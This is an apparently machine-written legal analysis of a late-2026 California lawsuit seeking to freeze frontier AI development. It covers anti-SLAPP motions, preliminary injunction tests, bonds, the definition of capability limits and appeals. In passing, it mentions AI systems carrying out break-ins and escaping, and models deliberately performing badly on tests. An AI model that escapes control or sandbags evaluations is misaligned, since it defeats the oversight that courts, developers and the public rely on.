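The companies could raise free speech early with an anti-SLAPP motion under section 425.16 of the Code of Civil Procedure. If the judge agrees that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning on a public issue, the plaintiffs must show with evidence that the claim has at least minimal merit. They may have to do so before obtaining internal company documents. A defendant that wins the motion also recovers its legal fees.

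In *Baral v. Schnitt* (2016), the California Supreme Court allowed defendants to use this kind of motion to strike allegations of protected activity without defeating the whole claim. A company could therefore leave the break-ins out of its motion and challenge only the ban on releasing new models.

To invoke section 425.16, a defendant would first have to show that protected speech is itself the wrong the nonprofits complain about. The California Supreme Court held in *Park v. Board of Trustees* (2017) that speech doesn't qualify if it is only evidence of some other wrong. The executives' warnings therefore don't bring the case within the statute, even though the complaint is full of them.

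The nonprofits have an answer that could end the motion sooner. In 2003 legislators concluded that companies were misusing the procedure and added section 425.17, which exempts lawsuits brought solely in the public interest. The plaintiffs must satisfy three conditions:

- they want nothing for themselves beyond what the public would get, apart from legal fees;
- the case would enforce an important public right and benefit a large number of people;
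- private enforcement is necessary, and costs the plaintiffs far more than they personally stand to gain.

The California Supreme Court reads "solely" strictly. In *Club Members for an Honest Election v. Sierra Club* (2008), it denied the exemption to people who wanted their own candidates installed on an organisation's board. The four nonprofits seem much more likely to qualify, because they seek no damages and a freeze would give them no benefit beyond what everyone else would receive. The companies could object that Bonta's suit makes private enforcement unnecessary, but he has sued only OpenAI and relies on narrower allegations.

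The exemption has exceptions, including one for suits over the creation of a "dramatic, literary, musical, political, or artistic work". A company might argue that a language model produces such works, but a judge would probably find that unconvincing, since the nonprofits are not suing over any poem or film.

The exemption also affects how long the motion could delay the case. A company that loses an ordinary anti-SLAPP motion can appeal immediately, and the appeal normally stops the trial court's work on the claims it covers, often for more than a year. If the judge denies the motion because section 425.17 applies, the company has no right to an immediate appeal.

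## When a judge could order a halt before trial

The nonprofits probably cannot get a full freeze before trial. A California judge can order one, but the nonprofits would have to ask for it in a separate motion, support it with evidence and promise to cover some of the companies' losses if the order proved wrong. Press reports up to early December 2026 mention no such motion. A narrower order, such as one on how OpenAI tests hacking agents, would be much easier to win.

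### Three kinds of order

A temporary restraining order is for emergencies and lasts only until the court can hear both sides on a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends. A permanent injunction is part of the final judgment.

LCW's *Records Requestors Can Be Required to Post a CCP Section 529 Undertaking* describes a Sacramento case that went through the first two stages. People who wanted the city's emails obtained a temporary restraining order to stop the city from deleting them, then a preliminary injunction that protected about 15 million emails while the case continued.

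The nonprofits' complaint requests an injunction at the end of the case. To get one before trial, they must also file a motion, normally at least 16 court days before the hearing. If they file on Monday 7 December, a judge could hear it on 30 December at the earliest.

A restraining order would be faster, but the nonprofits have made one harder to get because they waited. In October 2020 a San Francisco judge refused to issue one to stop Uber from campaigning to its drivers through their app. The campaign had begun in August, and the judge said a delay alone can justify a refusal. By 7 December the nonprofits will have waited 25 days since suing and more than four months since the July break-in. They could answer that they were responding to a series of incidents, some of which came to light only in October.

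### California's test

In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), Chief Justice Bird explained how California judges decide motions for a preliminary injunction. A company had a county permit to dispose of waste from geothermal plants and pesticide containers. The county's planning director found that about 66% of the waste the company took in over two months came from other industries, and the county obtained a preliminary injunction against the unauthorised waste.

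A judge estimates how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial, and weighs the harm the plaintiff would suffer before trial if a halt is refused against the harm the defendant would suffer if it is granted. A strong showing on one point can make up for a weak showing on the other. Bird wrote that the aim is to minimise the harm from an interim decision that turns out to be wrong.

The California Supreme Court held in *Butt v. State of California* (1992) that a court can't grant a preliminary injunction, however large the harm, unless the plaintiff has some possibility of winning. A judge who concludes that nuisance law does not cover training AI models, and that the "unfair" theory also fails, therefore could not grant the nonprofits a preliminary freeze, even if the judge shared all of Altman's fears.

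Governments can get an injunction before trial more easily. If a law authorises injunctions and a public body shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The judge then compares the two harms only if the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. Bird reasoned that lawmakers had already decided the conduct was harmful. Judges apply this presumption in UCL cases too. *no abuse of discretion in PI requiring advertiser to terminate liens* (2025) describes a UCL case in which a company had to remove liens from people's homes before trial.

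The nonprofits do not benefit from the presumption, because they are private parties. Bonta could use it if he asked for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI, but only for his own claims about unsafe testing.

If the companies moved the case to federal court, the judge would apply a stricter test, under which the plaintiff must be "likely to suffer irreparable harm" without the order. The US Supreme Court set that standard in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), where environmental groups wanted to restrict the navy's sonar training because it might injure whales. The Court held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and it lifted the restrictions the navy had challenged. The companies would probably cite *Winter* in state court as well, since the Court also had to weigh an uncertain danger against national security.

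### What each side would lose before trial

A federal judge, Richard Posner, turned the idea of minimising mistakes into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). California judges do not have to use it, but it makes the trade-off clear. Let *p* be the chance that the nonprofits will win at trial, *H* the harm a freeze would prevent before then, and *C* what the freeze would cost the companies. The judge should grant the freeze if

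*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose the judge gives the nonprofits a 10% chance of winning, and a freeze until trial would cost the five developers $100 billion. The freeze would then have to prevent more than $900 billion of harm. If the judge valued a life at $13 million, that would be about 69,000 lives. A freeze would save that many in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction before trial by about 1 in 116,000.

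So the formula favours the nonprofits as soon as the judge accepts any noticeable chance of extinction. But nobody can measure a change of 1 in 116,000, and the companies could similarly argue that a freeze would delay a stronger model that might help stop a pandemic. With numbers this small on both sides, the judge would have to go back to the evidence.

A plaintiff ordinarily needs evidence that it will be harmed before the trial takes place, a rule that the California Court of Appeal (2015) quoted from *White v. Davis* (2003). Harm that might come in 2040 counts for little if the trial is in 2029. In the case about Uber's messages, the judge considered only the next six days. Amodei's 25% estimate has no date, so on its own it is weak evidence about the next two or three years. But Platkin LLP alleges that the companies think they are "rapidly approaching" the point where AI improves itself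 without human intervention. If the nonprofits could prove that from the companies' own recent forecasts, they would have a much better argument for acting now.

The nonprofits' best evidence is of break-ins, but a freeze would not shut down the systems that carried them out. They would need an expert to explain why, for example, a model trained in 2027 would escape more often than current ones, even with any better safeguards its developer had added.

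The companies' losses are easier to prove, because their finance staff could estimate the revenue they expected from new models. The nonprofits could use Bird's opinion to answer part of this. The waste company also stood to lose substantial revenue, and the court did not consider that grave or irreparable. It could carry on with the waste its permit allowed, just as the AI companies could keep selling the models they had on 12 November. But the waste company had to overcome the presumption in the county's favour, which the AI companies would not have to do. Unlike permission to bury geothermal waste, an AI model also loses its value quickly if a competitor releases a better one.

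Some of the companies' chief executives have supported a slowdown, as the Associated Press noted, so it would be awkward for them to say under oath that one would ruin their companies. They could reply that they meant a slowdown that everyone joined. An order against all five developers would partly meet that condition. OpenAI has also already survived a pause of about a week.

Developers in China and elsewhere would not have to obey the order. According to Claims Journal, the Trump administration has avoided large-scale AI regulation because it fears losing ground to China. The companies would surely make the same argument. Continued work abroad would affect both sides of the comparison, making the freeze more damaging to the companies and less useful to the public.

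The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The federal government had argued that limiting emissions from American cars was pointless because emissions from China and India would grow. The Court answered that a reduction at home would still slow the global increase, whatever happened elsewhere. That ruling was about standing, however. Greenhouse gases also accumulate, so every tonne avoided helps a little, whereas one uncontrolled AI system anywhere may be enough for a catastrophe. In that case, stopping five developers would help only until somebody else reached the same level.

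If the best developer outside the case were nine months behind and kept going at the same pace, a two-year freeze would stop the world's frontier from advancing for nine months. That developer would then lead for the remaining 15 months. The nonprofits might plausibly argue that followers learn from the leaders' models and would slow down without them, but they would need evidence.

On the evidence so far, a judge would probably refuse to order the full freeze. The nonprofits' legal theory is untested, a freeze would almost certainly hurt the companies' business, and the nonprofits' evidence is weakest on what harm a freeze would prevent before trial. But an appeals court reverses this kind of decision only for an abuse of discretion, so if the nonprofits' experts persuaded the judge, the judge could order the freeze and the appeals court might well uphold it.

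The hearing itself could take a long time. In Bird's case, a dispute over what a waste permit allowed, the trial judge heard evidence on nine days over three months.

### The undertaking

Under California's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 529* (2022), a judge who grants an injunction "must require an undertaking" to pay the damages the injunction causes, up to a specified amount, if the court finally decides the plaintiff was not entitled to it. A company can object within five days that the amount is too low. If the judge agrees and the nonprofits don't provide a sufficient undertaking in time, the judge must dissolve the injunction.

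The judge bases the amount of the undertaking on the harm the order is likely to cause. In *ABBA Rubber v. Seaquist* (1991), a trial judge had stopped a business from soliciting a competitor's customers and set the undertaking at $1,000. The Court of Appeal found this too low, since the business could lose profits and would have to pay lawyers to fight the order. A halt could cost five leading AI developers billions of dollars in profits.

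A plaintiff usually buys the guarantee from a surety, a company that promises to pay and then recovers the money from the plaintiff. If the judge set the undertaking at $1 billion and a surety charged 1% a year, the nonprofits would owe $10 million a year in fees. The surety would also want collateral, and four campaign groups could hardly provide enough for such a sum. Nobody has to give the public a matching guarantee in case the judge wrongly refuses the injunction. The companies probably could not buy one if Anthropic was right to warn investors that losses from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

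A public purpose does not exempt a private plaintiff from the undertaking requirement. In the Sacramento case, *Stevenson v. City of Sacramento* (2020), the people seeking the emails argued that an undertaking would discourage others from asking for public records. But section 529's list of exemptions did not include them, according to BBK's *CPRA Requesters Could Pay Agency Costs to Store Emails*. They had to guarantee $2,349.50, the amount the city expected to spend on keeping the emails.

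A judge can waive the undertaking for a plaintiff who cannot afford one. Alexi's *May a party seeking a preliminary injunction be exempted* cites *Conover v. Hall* (1974), in which the California Supreme Court let welfare claimants block a state rule without an adequate undertaking. The judge considers the kind of case, whether the party the undertaking would protect is public or private, and how a waiver might harm that party. The nonprofits could say they are suing on everyone's behalf and have nothing to gain. The companies would answer that they could lose billions and have no way to recover the money. A judge might hesitate to waive the whole amount for organisations that can pay staff and lawyers, and might instead set a sum they could only just afford.

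California's *Code of Civil Procedure section 995.220* exempts state and local governments and their officers from posting a bond. Bonta could therefore ask for a preliminary injunction with the presumption in his favor and nothing to pay if he lost. If a California judge halts any AI development before trial, the request will more likely have come from a public lawyer than from these four groups.

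### What "more capable" would mean

A company that risks penalties for contempt must be able to tell what a court order forbids. In *People of the State of California v. Maplebear Inc.*, a judge barred Instacart from "failing to comply with California employment law" towards some of its workers, according to the California Court of Appeal. That order was vague, but Instacart could at least look up the law, whereas no law defines how capable an AI system is.

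According to EconoTimes's paraphrase, the nonprofits want to bar the defendants from building or releasing AI systems "more capable than their most capable systems" on the day of the filing. "Their" could refer to each company's own best system or to the best system any of them had. Hetzscholdt's description is ambiguous in the same way. It is also unclear whether a system counts if the company had built it but not yet released it.

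| How a judge reads the limit | What SpaceX could do | What a company with a stronger unreleased model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's best released system | Not catch up with its rivals | Not release it |
| Each company's best system, released or not | Release its best existing model, but build nothing better | Release it |
| The best released system of all five | Catch up with the leader | Release it only if it is no better than the leader's |
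| The best system of all five, released or not | Catch up with the best secret model | Release it |

The most natural reading is that each company has its own limit. That would hurt SpaceX most, because a Grok that only matched Anthropic's Claude would break the order, while Anthropic could go on selling Claude. On 10 November Elon Musk said that Grok 4.8, which SpaceX had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported. If only released systems count toward the limit, SpaceX could not release even Grok 4.8, assuming that it improved on the previous Grok. If unreleased systems also count, SpaceX could release Grok 4.8 but not Grok 5, which Musk expected to pass Opus 5.5 within months.

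A shared limit would be fairer to SpaceX but would fit the nonprofits' argument less well. The nonprofits say none of these companies can control its systems, so they would not want the companies that are behind to catch up. If the limit included secret models, it would also be hard to apply, because a company would need to know what its competitors had built.

Somebody then has to measure capability, which is difficult, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows. In November it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out the rules of unfamiliar games, but only with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 79% with the standard setup, which is higher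 than Astra's score with that setup but lower than its score with the adapted one.

If OpenAI already had Astra on 12 November, its limit on this test would depend on which score the judge used. With the standard score, the limit would be 70.3%, and OpenAI might exceed it just by improving the software around the model, without any new training. A customer could perhaps do the same, and it would be odd to punish OpenAI for that. With the adapted score, the limit would be 100%, which no later model could exceed, so the test could never reveal a violation.

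Other tests have similar problems, and models improve unevenly, so a new version might be better at chemistry but worse at law. If "more capable" means better at anything, the order would prohibit almost every update, including many safety fixes. If it means better at everything, a company could comply by making its new model slightly worse at one subject. An average over many tests would be more sensible, but the judge would have to choose the tests and their weights.

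Safeguards complicate this further. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anyone can use Fable, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which can give more help with hacking. If Anthropic loosened Fable's safeguards, the model would be no more capable, but the public would have access to a more dangerous product.

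Each company would also want the court to believe that its system of 12 November was very capable, which would raise its limit, and that its later systems were less capable than they looked. Some models can deliberately perform badly on tests, and a company could get a low score in less obvious ways, such as giving the model less time. A judge could appoint an independent expert under section 730 of the Evidence Code, perhaps from an evaluator such as METR. That expert would need access to secret models for as long as the freeze lasted.

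A limit on computing power would be easier to check. SB 53 already defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A judge could forbid any training run larger than the company's largest before 12 November. Models would still improve, but more slowly, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. The nonprofits might accept this as better than an order nobody can enforce.

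### Narrower orders

A judge who found the freeze too costly or too vague could grant a narrower order. Under Posner's formula, an order that costs the defendant much less can be justified by preventing much less harm. If an order would cost OpenAI $20 million and the nonprofits had a 10% chance of winning, it would need to prevent only $180 million of harm. One serious break-in at a hospital network might cause that much. The undertaking would also be smaller.

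The least burdensome order would be one to preserve evidence. The judge could tell each company to keep a copy of its best models as they stood on 12 November, along with its test records. Without those copies, nobody could later measure whether a new system was more capable. This order would resemble the one to keep the Sacramento emails, but the companies would want strict protection against theft of the models.

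An order to keep OpenAI's hacking tests off the internet would do more for safety, and an engineer could check whether the company was complying. The judge might apply the order to Anthropic too if the evidence supported doing so.

The judge could also require the companies to tell the court, say, 30 days before they started a much larger training run or released a new frontier model. The nonprofits could then ask for an order about that model, and the judge would have something specific to examine. The companies would dislike this, because competitors and investors would learn their plans if a notice leaked.

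A judge could also grant a limited form of the nonprofits' second request by requiring a human to approve each large experiment, rather than banning AI-directed research. At a company that runs thousands of experiments a day, though, staff might approve them without careful review.

A San Francisco judge could also allow new models only if they had outside safeguards or proof of alignment, as Florida and eight other states want in their suits against OpenAI. But the judge would then have to decide whether a safeguard was good enough, which is not much easier than measuring capability.

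The nonprofits may not want to ask for any of these smaller orders. If they told a judge that isolated test computers would make them safer, the companies would quote that statement when the nonprofits argued for the freeze. The nonprofits could reduce this risk by calling the smaller order a stopgap until trial. Winning one would still be valuable, because the judge would first have to find that they had some chance of winning the case.

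### Whether an appeal would suspend the freeze

If the judge granted a freeze, the companies would appeal at once, but they would have to obey it in the meantime unless it was suspended. In *Daly v. San Bernardino County Board of Supervisors* (2021), Justice Kruger explained that in California an appeal automatically suspends a mandatory injunction, which orders somebody to do something, but not a prohibitory injunction, which orders somebody not to do something.

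The aim is to keep things as they are until the appeals court decides. In Kruger's case, a judge had ordered a county board to remove one of its members and seat a replacement chosen by the governor. That order was mandatory, so the member could stay on the board during the appeal.

A freeze looks prohibitory because it would bar the companies from building or releasing stronger systems. They might reply that they are already building them, so an order to stop would change the present situation. San Francisco made that argument in *United Railroads v. Superior Court* (1916), after a judge ordered the city to stop running extra streetcars on a private company's tracks. The California Supreme Court rejected it, comparing the order to one "telling a man to desist from throwing his rubbish" onto a neighbour's land. If stopping repeated conduct counted as a positive act, almost every injunction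 against such conduct would be mandatory.

The companies could instead cite *Byington v. Superior Court* (1939), in which the same court treated a limit on how much river water San Francisco could store as mandatory, because the city would have had to give up a right it claimed. An AI company could say it has a similar right to use its own computers. But Kruger admitted that the court could just as plausibly have called the water order prohibitory, and the streetcar case is closer to this one.

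Models released after 12 November are a harder case. If a judge granted the freeze in March 2027, a company might have to withdraw a model that customers had been using since January. According to Kruger, an order can remain prohibitory even if obeying it takes some incidental action, such as removing a banned trade name from a sign. Taking a model offline might count as incidental. In response, a company could cite *Paramount Pictures v. Davis* (1964), in which a judge ordered the actress Bette Davis to do another day's filming for Paramount while she was under contract for a different film. The Court of Appeal considered that order mandatory, partly because it would have made her break the other contract. A developer that had promised customers its newest model might be in a similar position, so the part of the freeze covering those models might be suspended while the rest took effect.

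Under this rule, an appeal would automatically suspend an order to install a monitoring system or hire an outside inspector, because such orders are mandatory, while the much more drastic freeze would stay in force. Judges are also more reluctant to grant mandatory orders before trial. *Tentative Ruling* (Long, 2023) says they reserve them for "extreme cases". The nonprofits could avoid some of these problems by asking for prohibitions, such as an order not to run agents without a monitor.

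Even a prohibitory freeze might not last long, because both the trial judge and the appeal court can choose to suspend it. The appeal court asks whether the case raises difficult legal questions and whether a win on appeal would be worthless without a suspension. The companies could easily show that the legal questions are difficult, and they would argue that winning on appeal could not restore a lost lead. The nonprofits would respond that a catastrophe could not be undone either, but the judges might still prefer to suspend the freeze until they had studied the law.

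San Francisco's last major case of this kind went that way. On 10 August 2020, at the request of the state and several cities, a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as independent contractors. The judge delayed the order for 10 days, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Becerra Secures Early Court Victory*. Uber (2020) argued that the order was mandatory, since the company would have to reclassify its drivers as employees, and asked for a suspension throughout the appeal. The order was suspended on 20 August. The appeal court upheld the order in October but left the suspension in place for at least 60 days after the appeal formally ended, according to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2020). On 3 November, before the order had taken effect, California's voters passed Proposition 22, which let the companies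 keep treating drivers as contractors.
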